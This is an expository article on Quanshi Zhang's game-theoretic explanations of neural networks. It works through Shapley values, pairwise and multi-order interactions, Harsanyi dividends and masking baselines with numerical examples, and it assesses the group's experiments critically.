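# Quanshi Zhang's use of Shapley values and multi-order interactions to explain neural networks

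## How a neural network is treated as a game between its inputs

Quanshi Zhang is a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose research group explains trained neural networks with cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players who act together should divide their winnings. The group treats the parts of a single input, such as the words in a sentence or the patches of a photograph, as the players, and the network's output score as their winnings. It then computes how much each part contributes to the score, called its Shapley value, and how much one part's contribution depends on the presence of another, called their interaction.

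Zhang leads an explainable-AI group at the university's John Hopcroft Center. His earlier work aimed at image networks whose internal units people could interpret, according to the Center's profile *Quanshi Zhang*. The game-theoretic papers, which all build on a single function, v(S), began to appear around 2020, and by 2024 there were more than fifteen. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by purpose. Some try to extract and count the interactions that a network encodes. Others use interactions to explain why a network generalizes (works on data outside its training set) or why it resists, or fails to resist, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. A last group looks for what separately invented deep learning methods have in common. One paper in this group argues that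 fourteen methods for scoring the importance of inputs all divide up the same interaction effects by different rules. *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and Zhang, 2025) asks whether interactions could serve as a first-principles explanation of a network.

### The score on a masked input

Each game involves a trained network and one input, whose n variables form the set N. For any subset S of N, v(S) is the network's output score when the researcher keeps the variables in S and masks the rest by overwriting each with a baseline value such as zero. So v(N) is the score on the intact input, and v(∅) is the score when every variable is masked. The network does not change, but each new sentence or image defines a new game.

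The score has to be a single number. *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses the raw score of the correct category, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Several later papers use the log odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that answer. For language models, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log odds of each token (word or piece of a word) in a target answer.

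A game with three inputs a, b and c is enough to show how the measures behave. Its score gains 1 if c is present, gains 2 if a and b are both present, and loses 3 if all three are. That gives eight values of v:

| Inputs kept | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule for dividing a reward in 1953. Start from the fully masked input, restore the inputs one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when input i arrives. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average of that change over all possible orders:

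φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The standard argument for the rule is that no other rule satisfies all four axioms listed in *TopoSHAP* (2026). Efficiency requires the values to add up to the whole reward, which for a network is v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry requires two inputs that always change the score by the same amount to get the same value. The null player axiom requires an input that never changes the score to get zero. Linearity requires that when two games are added, their values are added too.

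In the example, c adds 1 when it comes first or second and lowers the output from 2 to 0 when it comes last. Its contributions across the six orders are 1, 1, 1, 1, −2 and −2, so φ(c) = 0. Input a adds 2 in the one order where it follows b and precedes c, subtracts 1 in the two orders where it comes last, and adds nothing in the other three, so φ(a) = 0. The same holds for b. All three inputs have a Shapley value of zero, as they would if the network ignored them, even though masking c alone would raise the output from 0 to 2.

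These scores are consistent with the axioms. The full input scores no better than the empty one, so the efficiency axiom leaves nothing to divide among the inputs, and the effects that would have shown up in the individual scores cancel. But the scores don't tell a reader what the network does with a, b and c. Huiqi Deng, a collaborator of Zhang's at Xi'an Jiaotong University, illustrates this problem in *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation* (2025) with the words "never", "fails" and "impress", which form a double negation that a separate score for each word does not reveal.

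### The interaction between two inputs

There are two ways to say what it means for inputs i and j to interact, and they lead to the same number.

On the first, i and j become one player, always kept or masked together. Their interaction is the Shapley value of this joint player, minus the value that i has in a game where j is always masked, minus the value that j has in a game where i is always masked. A positive result means that the pair is worth more together than apart. Let S be the context, the set of other inputs left unmasked. In that context the joint player adds v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S), while i alone adds v(S∪{i}) − v(S) and j alone adds v(S∪{j}) − v(S). Subtract the last two from the first, put the positive terms together, and what remains is

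Δv(i,j,S) = [ v(S∪{i,j}) + v(S) ] − [ v(S∪{i}) + v(S∪{j}) ]

Each of the three games has n − 1 players, so the Shapley formula gives a context of a certain size the same weight in all of them. This is why the subtraction can go term by term, and why the interaction is a weighted average of Δv:

I(i,j) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i,j} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δv(i,j,S)

In the second reading, I(i,j) is the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always masked. In context S, input i adds v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j}) in the first case and v(S∪{i}) − v(S) in the second. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the same four terms as the first reading. Swapping i and j doesn't change these terms, so I(i,j) = I(j,i), which means that j changes the value of i by exactly as much as i changes the value of j.

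With three inputs, each pair has only two contexts, the empty one and the third input, and each gets half the weight. For a and b, Δv is (2 + 0) − (0 + 0) = 2 in the empty context and (0 + 1) − (1 + 1) = −1 when c is present, so I(a,b) = 0.5. For a and c, it is (1 + 0) − (0 + 1) = 0 in the empty context and (0 + 0) − (2 + 1) = −3 when b is present, so I(a,c) = −1.5, and I(b,c) is the same. These interactions partly show the structure that was not visible in the Shapley values. On average, a and b add more to v together than separately, while c and either of the others add less together than separately.

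The a–c pair also shows why the measure has to average over contexts. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) consider and reject a simpler measure that compares the two inputs with everything else masked. In the example, it would return 0 for a and c and miss their conflict. But averaging hides differences between contexts. The 0.5 for a and b combines a gain of 2 in one context with a loss of 1 in the other, so the group went on to separate interactions by the size of the context.

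The pairwise index predates the work of Zhang's group. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined it in 1999, for subsets of any size, in an axiomatic study of cooperative games, and Scott Lundberg and colleagues had applied a pairwise version to models built from decision trees by 2018. The group's own *Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) says that its I(i,j) is essentially the Grabisch–Roubens index for a pair. The group added the split by context size, a single measure for the interactions inside a larger group of inputs (in place of one number per subset), and a long series of experiments on deep networks.

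### Cost, sampling and patches

The sums above run over every subset of the inputs, so an exact calculation means running the network once for each of the 2ⁿ ways to mask them. A ten-word sentence takes 1,024 runs. To check their approximations against exact values, Zhang, Xie and colleagues had to use sentences of fewer than 12 words.

Shapley values are usually estimated by sampling, and the group takes its method from 2009 work by Javier Castro and colleagues. The Shapley weights are equivalent to choosing a context size uniformly at random and then choosing a random context of that size. One can therefore draw a size between 0 and n − 1, draw that many other inputs, run the network with and without i, and average the differences over many draws. A pairwise interaction needs four runs per draw instead of two, and sizes from 0 to n − 2. To test how much the random draws affect the results,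 Zhang, Xie and colleagues repeatedly calculated a group-level measure on five language networks and two datasets. With more than 1,000 samples, the average difference between repeated results was less than a tenth of their average magnitude, and the researchers judged the measure stable above 2,000 samples.

A photograph with tens of thousands of pixels has too many even for sampling, and single pixels mean little, so the group uses patches as players. Zhang, Xie and colleagues divide images into a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 256 players. These form about 10⁷⁷ subsets, which can be sampled but not enumerated. Other papers use fewer players. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) takes ten patches at random from the central part of an 8 × 8 division of an image's internal representation. For text, it takes ten meaningful words from each sentence.

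These simplifications slightly change what the measures capture. Because each patch is a single player, the measures miss any interaction between pixels within it. When only ten patches or words are players, they also miss interactions with anything outside those ten.

### What a masked input stands for

A person can simply be left out of a game, but every position in a network's input must hold some number, so masking a patch means replacing it with other content. The results depend on the replacement. An image with half its patches painted grey may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case v(S) measures the network's response to an unusual image and is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary ones. The uniqueness of the Shapley value doesn't solve these problems, because the axioms determine only how to divide v among the players, not how to define it.

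The group has masked inputs in different ways. Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced masked words with zero vectors. Deng and colleagues describe the average of each variable over the data as the typical choice. *Revisiting Generalization Power* returned to zero for image features, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use a vector meant to represent a "no-information" state. Because of these differences, the sizes of interactions may not be comparable across these papers.

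Zhang's own group gives the fullest treatment of the problem. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call it "a significant theoretical flaw" of methods that rely on masking. They note that black or grey squares can create edges that were not in the image, and that blurring leaves the coarse shapes in place. They also show how badly a baseline can distort the result, using the function f = w(x − 2)(y − 3) at x = 3, y = 4. With baseline values of 2 for x and 3 for y, masking either variable brings f to zero, and each variable gets a Shapley value of 0.5w. With a baseline value of 1 for both, the Shapley values become −w for x and 0 for y, and the pairwise interaction, by the formula above, goes from w to 6w.

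Their remedy is to learn the baseline values, and it uses a finer quantity, the Harsanyi dividend U(S), which is the part of the score that appears only when all inputs in S are present:

U(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

In the three-input game, the dividends match the rule that defines it: 1 for {c}, 2 for {a,b}, −3 for {a,b,c} and zero for the rest. Ren and colleagues call a set with a sizeable dividend a causal pattern. They prove that m wrong baseline values can make a function with one such pattern appear to have up to 2ᵐ, most of them involving fewer inputs than the real one. They therefore define the best baseline values as those that leave the fewest patterns. Counting patterns directly would again take exponential time, so they use gradient descent to adjust the baseline values and shrink the contributions that inputs make in small contexts, where the spurious patterns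 appear.

To compare baselines on real images, they masked random cells of an 8 × 8 grid in 20 handwritten digits (from the MNIST dataset) and 20 small colour photographs (from CIFAR-10). They then took the total strength of the patterns in the masked images, subtracted the strength found in white noise, and divided the result by the total strength in the original images. A good baseline should give a low ratio.

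| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the unmasked inputs | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline values do best on both digits and photographs. Of the two baselines the group has used most, the average does much better than zero on digits but worse on photographs. When digits were masked with zero, they contained more pattern strength than the intact digits.

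It is less clear how much the last row proves, because the ratio measures roughly what the method is designed to reduce. The tests with known answers are better evidence. On 100 artificial functions, the method put at least 98 percent of baseline values on the correct side of 0.5, whether it started from 0, 0.5 or 1. On functions from an earlier paper by other researchers, it put 87 to 92 percent on the correct side, though only 61 of the 92 variables in those functions had a baseline value that could be determined. On a set of artificial arithmetic functions, all the Shapley values it produced were correct, compared with 83 percent using zero as the baseline and 73 percent using averages. The gap was smaller for a decision tree built on MNIST images, at 97 percent compared with 93 percent.

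But these tests rely on an assumption about which baseline values are "correct". The dividends add up to the network's output on every masked input whatever the baseline values are, so agreement with the network cannot single out one baseline. Ren and colleagues use Occam's razor to choose one. Their two-variable function can be multiplied out to wxy − 3wx − 2wy + 6w, which is the same function but has four patterns with zero baselines. Ren and colleagues prefer the factored form when they call 2 and 3 the true baseline values. That preference may well be sensible, but it assumes a view of what counts as a good explanation, and they acknowledge that a real photograph has no known answer to test it against. They also say that the method requires a lot of computation, and report that a few input dimensions settle on different values from different starting points.

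Learning better baseline values does not remove the worry about strange inputs either. Ren and colleagues reply that an odd-looking baseline need not produce odd behaviour, since that depends on the network. This seems right, but it means that someone has to check each network. Ren, Gao and colleagues later proved that only a few dividends matter in a trained network, but they had to assume that the network works on partly masked inputs and that its confidence does not fall sharply on them.

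## How interactions within a group of inputs are measured

A pairwise interaction covers only two inputs, but many of the patterns a network could use involve more. Zhang, Xie and colleagues give the example of the eyes, nose and mouth of a face, which help a network detect a person only in combination. The Grabisch–Roubens index gives a separate number for every subset, and a group of ten inputs has 1,013 subsets with at least two members. In their 2021 AAAI paper on multivariate interactions, Zhang, Xie and colleagues wanted one number for the whole group.

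### The group interaction

Let A be a group of m inputs, with at least one input outside it. The group interaction B([A]) extends the idea of the joint player from pairs to larger groups. Treat A as a single player [A], compute its Shapley value, and subtract the value that each member has in a game where the rest of A stays masked:

B([A]) = φ([A]) − Σ over i ∈ A of φ(i), with the other members of A masked

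To see what this number contains, take a context S of inputs outside A. Unmasking the whole group changes the score by v(S∪A) − v(S), and this change splits exactly into one effect for each non-empty subset L of A:

Δv(L,S) = Σ over K ⊆ L of (−1)^(|L| − |K|) · v(S∪K)

For a single input, this is the change when that input arrives. For a pair, it is the four-term expression behind the pairwise interaction. For a larger subset, it is what the subset adds once the effects of all its smaller subsets are removed. Every game in the definition has n − m + 1 players, so all of them weight the contexts alike. Write I_A(L) for the weighted average of Δv(L,S) over the contexts. The averages for single inputs are exactly what the definition subtracts, which leaves

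B([A]) = Σ over L ⊆ A with |L| ≥ 2 of I_A(L)

So B([A]) adds up the interaction indices of all subsets with two or more members, each computed with the rest of A masked.

Since the definition needs an input outside the group, let the three-input game gain a fourth input, d, which never changes the score, and let A = {a,b,c}. The joint player is worth v({a,b,c}) − v(∅) = 0. Alone, a and b are worth 0 and c is worth 1, so B([A]) = 0 − 1 = −1. The subset effects give the same answer: 2 for {a,b}, −3 for {a,b,c} and 0 for the other two pairs. (The pair {a,b} scored 0.5 in the pairwise calculation because c was present half the time. Here c stays masked.)

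The −1 combines a gain of 2 with a loss of 3, so it doesn't mean that the inputs interfere only slightly with each other. If the three-way effect were −2 instead of −3, B([A]) would be zero, the same as for three inputs that don't interact.

### Measuring positive and negative effects together

Adding up the absolute values of the subset effects would prevent the cancellation. In the example the sum is 5. But this again means computing every subset, so Zhang, Xie and colleagues approximate the sum by dividing the group into coalitions. For any such partition, they add up the Shapley values of its coalitions, each computed with the rest of A masked. T([A]) is the highest total that any partition reaches minus the lowest:

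T([A]) = max over partitions of Σ φ(C) − min over partitions of Σ φ(C)

| Partition of A | Total reward |
|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| {a,b}, {c} | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| {a,c}, {b} | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| {a}, {b,c} | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| {a,b,c} | 0 |

The best partition separates c from the other two and gives a total of 3, while the worst puts all three together and gives 0, so T([A]) = 3. This is less than 5, the sum of the absolute effects, because a coalition includes the effects of all its subsets. Any partition that includes the −3 of {a,b,c} therefore also includes the 2 of {a,b}. For the same reason, T([A]) can be much smaller than the sum of absolute effects, though it can never exceed it.

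Zhang, Xie and colleagues simplify the search for the two extremes by considering only groups of consecutive words, split into coalitions that are also consecutive. They give each pair of neighbouring words a probability of belonging to the same coalition, then draw a yes or no for each pair. With six words, the draws yes, yes, no, no, yes produce the coalitions {1,2,3}, {4} and {5,6}. They estimate the Shapley values of these coalitions by sampling contexts, and use the gradient to adjust each probability to raise the expected total. To find the minimum, they run a second search that adjusts the probabilities to lower it.

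Suppose a, b and c appear in that order, and the probabilities of joining a with b and b with c both start at 0.5. Partitions that join a and b score 1.5 on average and those that separate them score 1, so the first probability rises. Partitions that join b and c score 0.5 on average and those that separate them score 2, so the second probability falls. The search therefore moves toward the correct partition, {a,b}, {c}. The computation it requires grows only in proportion to the length of the sentence.

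### Tests on formulas and film reviews

No one knows the true coalitions inside a trained network, so Zhang, Xie and colleagues first tested the search on formulas. They built three datasets of 10,000 formulas each, with variables equal to 0 or 1. One dataset mixes addition and multiplication, as in x₁ + x₂x₃ + x₄x₅. Another mixes AND with OR, and the last uses exponents and addition. The search for the maximum should put variables joined by multiplication or AND in the same coalition and keep variables joined by OR apart. The score is the share of operations that a method handles correctly.

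| Method | Addition and multiplication | AND and OR | Exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grouping | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Grouping by importance scores | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.846 |
| Grouping by pairwise interaction | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Partition search | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The pairwise method merges variables whose interaction is above zero, and its results are almost the same as the partition search's. These results show that the search works on easy cases, but they give little reason to prefer it. A harder test would use formulas in which pairs and larger groups have opposite effects. For example, three inputs might score 0 alone, −1 in any pair and −0.5 all together. Each pairwise interaction would be +0.25, so the pairwise method would merge all three inputs, although their separate scores add up to 0, which is higher than their joint score.

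Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained five language models of different designs, including BERT, on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They found that the estimated T([A]) was accurate enough after 100 rounds of updates on the short sentences for which they could calculate exact values. When they computed T([A]) from BERT's internal layers instead of its final score, it grew from layer to layer, so they concluded that the network builds up its word combinations gradually.

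The paper calls these coalitions "prototype features", meaning combinations that the network has memorized and uses to reach its answer. In the paper's film-review examples, BERT often treats a short clause or noun phrase as one coalition, splits a string of words at "and" or a comma, and groups a run of adjectives separately from the phrase they modify. One review, which BERT wrongly classed as negative, called a film a "morose and humorless horror movie" but praised its approach to creepiness. The maximizing partition contained "humorless horror movie" as a coalition, and the minimizing one contained most of the words of praise.

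These examples are plausible, but the paper presents only a selection and does not count how often the coalitions match grammatical phrases across a dataset. Restricting coalitions to unbroken strings also makes some resemblance to phrases likely. Zhang, Xie and colleagues defend the restriction with earlier evidence that words far apart interact much less than neighbours, but that can't hold for every task. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes a question-answering network in which "percentage" in the question interacts with "percent" in the passage. A search limited to neighbouring words could not group these two together.

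### Rival extensions of the Shapley value

B([A]) and T([A]) also depend on a choice that the Shapley axioms do not settle. The four axioms allow only one rule for scoring single inputs. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that natural versions of the same axioms allow many rules once groups are scored too. Researchers therefore have to add another requirement, and different requirements lead to different indices.

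Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom. For a pair, it amounts to reading I(i,j) as the change that j makes to the value of i. Their Shapley interaction index, which Zhang's group uses for pairs, is the only index that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom and agrees with the Shapley value for single inputs. However, it does not satisfy efficiency. The Shapley values of the single inputs already add up to the whole reward, so adding the interactions generally gives the wrong total.

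The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues keeps efficiency and drops the recursive axiom. The user chooses the maximum group size, k. With k = 2, each single input gets only its effect when all other inputs are masked, v({i}) − v(∅). Each pair gets the average of Δv(i,j,S) over random orders of the inputs, where S contains the inputs that come before both i and j. Any effect that needs three or more inputs is divided among the pairs.

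To compare the two indices, Dhamdhere and colleagues use a model that adds 1 for each of three inputs and a further amount, c, when all three are present. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair c/3, for a total of c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c. Making the scores add up to the output then requires subtracting the excess from the single inputs' scores, which become negative if c is large enough, even though each input adds 1.

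The two indices also differ for the game with a, b and c. The last column of the table gives the Harsanyi dividends, which Zhang's group uses in its later work.

| Inputs | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | Harsanyi dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| a, c | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b, c | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| a, b, c | −3 | not scored | −3 |
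| Sum | −5.5 | 0 | 0 |

An efficient index has to sum to zero in this game, but efficiency is not the only consideration. Dhamdhere and colleagues also consider a majority vote among three inputs, where the score is 1 if at least two are present. The interaction between any two inputs is 1 when the third is masked and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero for every pair, although the game consists entirely of interaction. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/3.

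Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley–Taylor index assigns too much of the interaction to groups of the largest size, and they propose another index, whose scores come as close as possible to reproducing v on all masked inputs. In *SHAP-IQ* (2023), Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues counted three competing definitions and called the choice of a unique one an open question. So when a paper reports that a group of words interacts strongly, the result depends partly on which index it used.

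### From one number to a list

Zhang's team later scored every subset separately instead of summarizing a group of inputs with one number. They used the Harsanyi dividend U(S), which was also used to learn baseline values. John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963, and mathematicians call it the Möbius transform. It equals the subset effect Δv in an empty context, where every input outside the subset is masked.

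The dividends add up to the score on every masked input, so the other measures amount to different ways of dividing them up. Ren, Gao and colleagues point out that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the inputs in its set. Input a therefore gets half of the 2 from {a,b} and a third of the −3 from {a,b,c}, for a total of zero. The pairwise interaction of a and b includes all of the 2 and half of the −3, for a total of 0.5.

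A set of 2ⁿ dividends can reproduce any 2ⁿ scores, even random ones, so the exact match with the network is unsurprising. The stronger claim is that a small number of dividends can nearly reproduce the scores. Ren, Gao and colleagues tested this on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. Of the 1,024 subsets of those words, between 29 and 51 on average had a dividend larger than 5 percent of the strongest one. They also report that the claim fails when a task depends on whether the number of inputs is odd or even, because every dividend then matters. It can also fail when the output contains random noise, because the dividend of a large subset adds up the noise from many scores.

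Dividends handle "all of these together" well and "any one of these" badly. A review might be negative if it contains "boring" or "disappointing". Written with dividends, x OR y becomes x + y − xy, and an OR over m words needs 2ᵐ − 1 terms. The group therefore splits the score into two parts, v = v_and + v_or. The AND interactions are the dividends of v_and. The OR interactions come from a mirror-image formula, which masks the inputs in T where the dividend would keep them:

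U_or(S) = − Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v_or(N∖T)

An OR interaction contributes its effect as soon as any member of S is present.

Every way of splitting v matches the network equally well, so the group picks the split that minimizes the sum of the interactions' absolute values, which favours a short list. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran this procedure twice on the same BERT model and sentence, changing only the procedure's starting values. Only 21 percent of the 100 strongest interactions were the same in both runs, which is a serious problem for a method meant to list a network's actual reasoning patterns. Their remedy is to analyze several networks trained for the same task and favour the interactions they share, reasoning that a pattern found in several networks is less likely to be an accident. This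 makes the lists more consistent, but it also builds agreement between networks into the method.

### Interactions shared by language models

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (June 2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues asked whether separately trained language models rely on the same interactions. The paper comes from Zhang's group, with Zhang as corresponding author, and another author lists an affiliation with SymtrustAI.com, which sells a diagnostic platform for AI models. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open models, from BERT to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each prompt, they chose ten words as inputs and a next token that both models rated highly. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared on both models' lists of interactions and pushed the score in the same direction.

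Each prediction involved 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared ones were stronger on average, involved fewer words and mostly raised the score of the predicted token, while the others largely cancelled each other out. Lou and colleagues then compared the net effect of the shared interactions with that of the rest. Among the more advanced models, the shared ones accounted for 61 to 77 percent on the financial texts. They describe this as more than two-thirds, but the lower end of the range is below that.

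The percentages are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because they are calculated after positive and negative effects cancel. If the shared interactions add 3 and the others add 10 and subtract 9, the shared ones get 75 percent, although they make up only 3 of the 22 points of total strength. The raw counts of shared interactions are also low. Two models that each picked 80 of the roughly 2,000 possible interactions at random would share one or two with the same direction of effect, so the bottom of the range is close to chance. Since Chen and colleagues got only 21 percent overlap from two runs on a single model, some of the apparent differences between models may come from the extraction procedure. The better evidence for common patterns is that the shared interactions are much stronger than the rest, but this evidence covers only single next-token predictions, and Lou and colleagues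 acknowledge that they did not test larger or closed models.

Two other studies from 2026 apply the same tools to training and to prompts. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, also from the group, report that fine-tuning a language model on examples mostly removes interactions that cancel each other out during about the first 1,000 steps, then mainly adds overfitted ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* is by Qin, Wang and colleagues at Tongji University, one of whom is a past co-author of Quanshi Zhang. They found that trivial changes to a prompt's format substantially altered most of the strong interactions even when the model's answer stayed the same.

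## How an interaction is split by the size of its context

The pairwise interaction I(i,j) averages over every context, so it can't show whether two inputs work together when little else is visible or only when almost everything is. In their *Technical Note*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues split the average by the number of other inputs left unmasked. The multi-order interaction of order m is

I^(m)(i,j) = average of Δv(i,j,S) over all contexts S ⊆ N∖{i,j} with exactly m members

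The order runs from 0, with no other input visible, to n − 2, with all of them visible. Since the Shapley weights favour no context size over another, I(i,j) is the plain average of the n − 1 orders:

I(i,j) = [ I^(0)(i,j) + I^(1)(i,j) + … + I^(n−2)(i,j) ] / (n − 1)

In the three-input game there are only two orders.

| Pair | I^(0) | I^(1) | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| a, c | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
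| b, c | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

For a and b, the two orders have opposite signs, while the −1.5 for the other two pairs comes entirely from order 1.

### Two eyes in a face

Zhang, Chen and colleagues illustrate the order with a picture of a face, where i and j are the eyes. At a low order, the network receives the eyes and a few scattered patches, so the eyes' interaction can depend only on them and some local detail. At a high order, most of the face is visible, and the interaction measures what the eyes jointly add to it. The *Technical Note* assumes that the eyes interact only when a face surrounds them, but gives no measurements.

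The order is the number of surrounding inputs. A tenth-order interaction between the eyes is still an interaction between two inputs, and the ten others may have no influence on it. Deng and colleagues likewise write that low and high orders describe the same pair under different conditions. The group's later papers instead use "order" for the number of inputs in an interacting set. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), a first-order interaction is the effect of a single input.

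### Adding the orders up to the output

Interactions of every order satisfy linearity and symmetry, as the Shapley value does, and I^(m)(i,j) equals I^(m)(j,i). An input that always changes the score by the same amount has no interaction with any other input.

Another property connects the orders to the contributions of single inputs. Let φ^(m)(i) be the average change that input i makes when exactly m others are present. Then

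φ^(m+1)(i) − φ^(m)(i) = average of I^(m)(i,j) over all j ≠ i

Order-m interactions therefore measure how the contribution of i changes when its context grows from m inputs to m + 1. In the example, c contributes 1 on its own, 1 on average with one other input present, and −2 with both present. The changes are 0 and −3, which equal the average interactions of c at orders 0 and 1.

The efficiency property follows from this. The Shapley value of i is the average of φ^(0)(i) to φ^(n−1)(i), and an interaction of order m enters n − 1 − m of those n terms. Since each term also averages over n − 1 partners, the weight of an order-m interaction is (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)). Summing over all inputs gives the formula in Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*:

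v(N) = v(∅) + Σ over i of [ v({i}) − v(∅) ] + Σ over i ≠ j, Σ over m of [ (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)) ] · I^(m)(i,j)

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each pair twice. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for order 0 and 1/6 for order 1. The inputs' separate effects add up to 1, all from c. Order 0 adds 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 4/3, and order 1 adds 2 × (−1 − 3 − 3) × 1/6 = −7/3. The total is 1 + 4/3 − 7/3 = 0, which equals the score on the full input.

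The weights shrink as the order rises. In an image with 256 patches, an interaction at order 0 counts 255 times as much toward the output as an equally strong one at order 254. A network can therefore have strong high-order interactions that contribute little to its output.

Deng, Ren and colleagues treat each weighted interaction as a reason for the network's output. The formula alone doesn't justify that reading, because it holds for any function, even one with random scores. The match between dividends and scores is equally general. The formula also isn't the only exact decomposition, since the Shapley values and the Harsanyi dividends each add up to the whole reward.

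*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows that every way of splitting a function into additive parts corresponds to a choice of v, and vice versa. Zhang's group has acknowledged the problem this freedom of choice creates for its dividends. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) raises the possibility that they are "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the output add up. Zhang, Ren and Lou likewise describe their interactions as one possible projection of whatever patterns a network contains. Evidence that interactions matter to a network has to come from elsewhere, for example from how they change when its training changes.

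### Isolating patterns of one size

A multi-order interaction also mixes patterns of different sizes. With c and d as the context, Δv(a,b,{c,d}) includes the effects of {a,b}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,d} and {a,b,c,d}. Zhang, Chen and colleagues isolate each one by subtracting everything that smaller contexts already produce:

R_T(i,j) = Σ over T′ ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |T′|) · Δv(i,j,T′)

This isolated effect is the Harsanyi dividend of the set containing i, j and the members of T. For a and b, it is 2 without c and −1 − 2 = −3 with c. Adding the two gives I^(1)(a,b) = −1.

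If R^(q)(i,j) is the average isolated effect over all sets T with q members, then

I^(m)(i,j) = Σ over q from 0 to m of C(m,q) · R^(q)(i,j)

where C(m,q) is the number of ways to choose q inputs from m. A context of ten inputs contains one pattern made up of the pair alone, ten with one further input and 252 with five.

A strong high-order interaction does not prove that the network has a large pattern, because the smaller patterns stay in the sum. For example, if a score rises by 2 when a and b are both present and nothing else affects it, I^(m)(a,b) is 2 at every order. Only a change in I^(m)(a,b) from one order to the next shows that other inputs affect the pair.

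### Why dropout might weaken interactions

The first main use of these measures was to explain dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of a network's internal units at each step. Engineers use it to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020; published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021) argues that dropout works by suppressing interactions.

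In this application, the players are units in an internal layer, and masking a unit sets it to zero. This avoids some of the problems with baseline values because dropout also sets units to zero during training.

The argument begins by counting patterns, which requires no assumption about the network. Suppose the context of i and j has s units, and r of them remain after dropout. A pattern that needs q of the context units can occur in C(s,q) places before dropout and C(r,q) afterwards. If five of ten units remain, half the patterns that need one context unit remain, along with 22 percent of those that need two, 8 percent of those that need three and 0.4 percent of those that need five. Patterns that need more than five disappear.

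To get from fewer patterns to a weaker interaction, Zhang, Li and colleagues have to assume that the components of most sizes have the same sign, so that removing some of them brings the total closer to zero. This assumption fails in the three-input game. With c present, a and b have an interaction of −1, and dropping c changes it to 2, which is twice as strong. If dropout removes c 90 percent of the time, their average interaction is 1.7.

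Later results from the group cast doubt on the assumption, especially for overfitted networks. *Revisiting Generalization Power* associates overfitting with interactions among many inputs that offset one another. Zhang, Ren and Lou found that, after adding up the effects of each set size, an average of 38 percent of interaction strength is left in language models and 25 percent in image networks. These figures don't contradict the assumption, which allows patterns of the same size to cancel. But when most of the strength cancels, the sign of the remainder may be nearly accidental. These later measurements also used input words and patches, whereas the dropout argument is about internal units.

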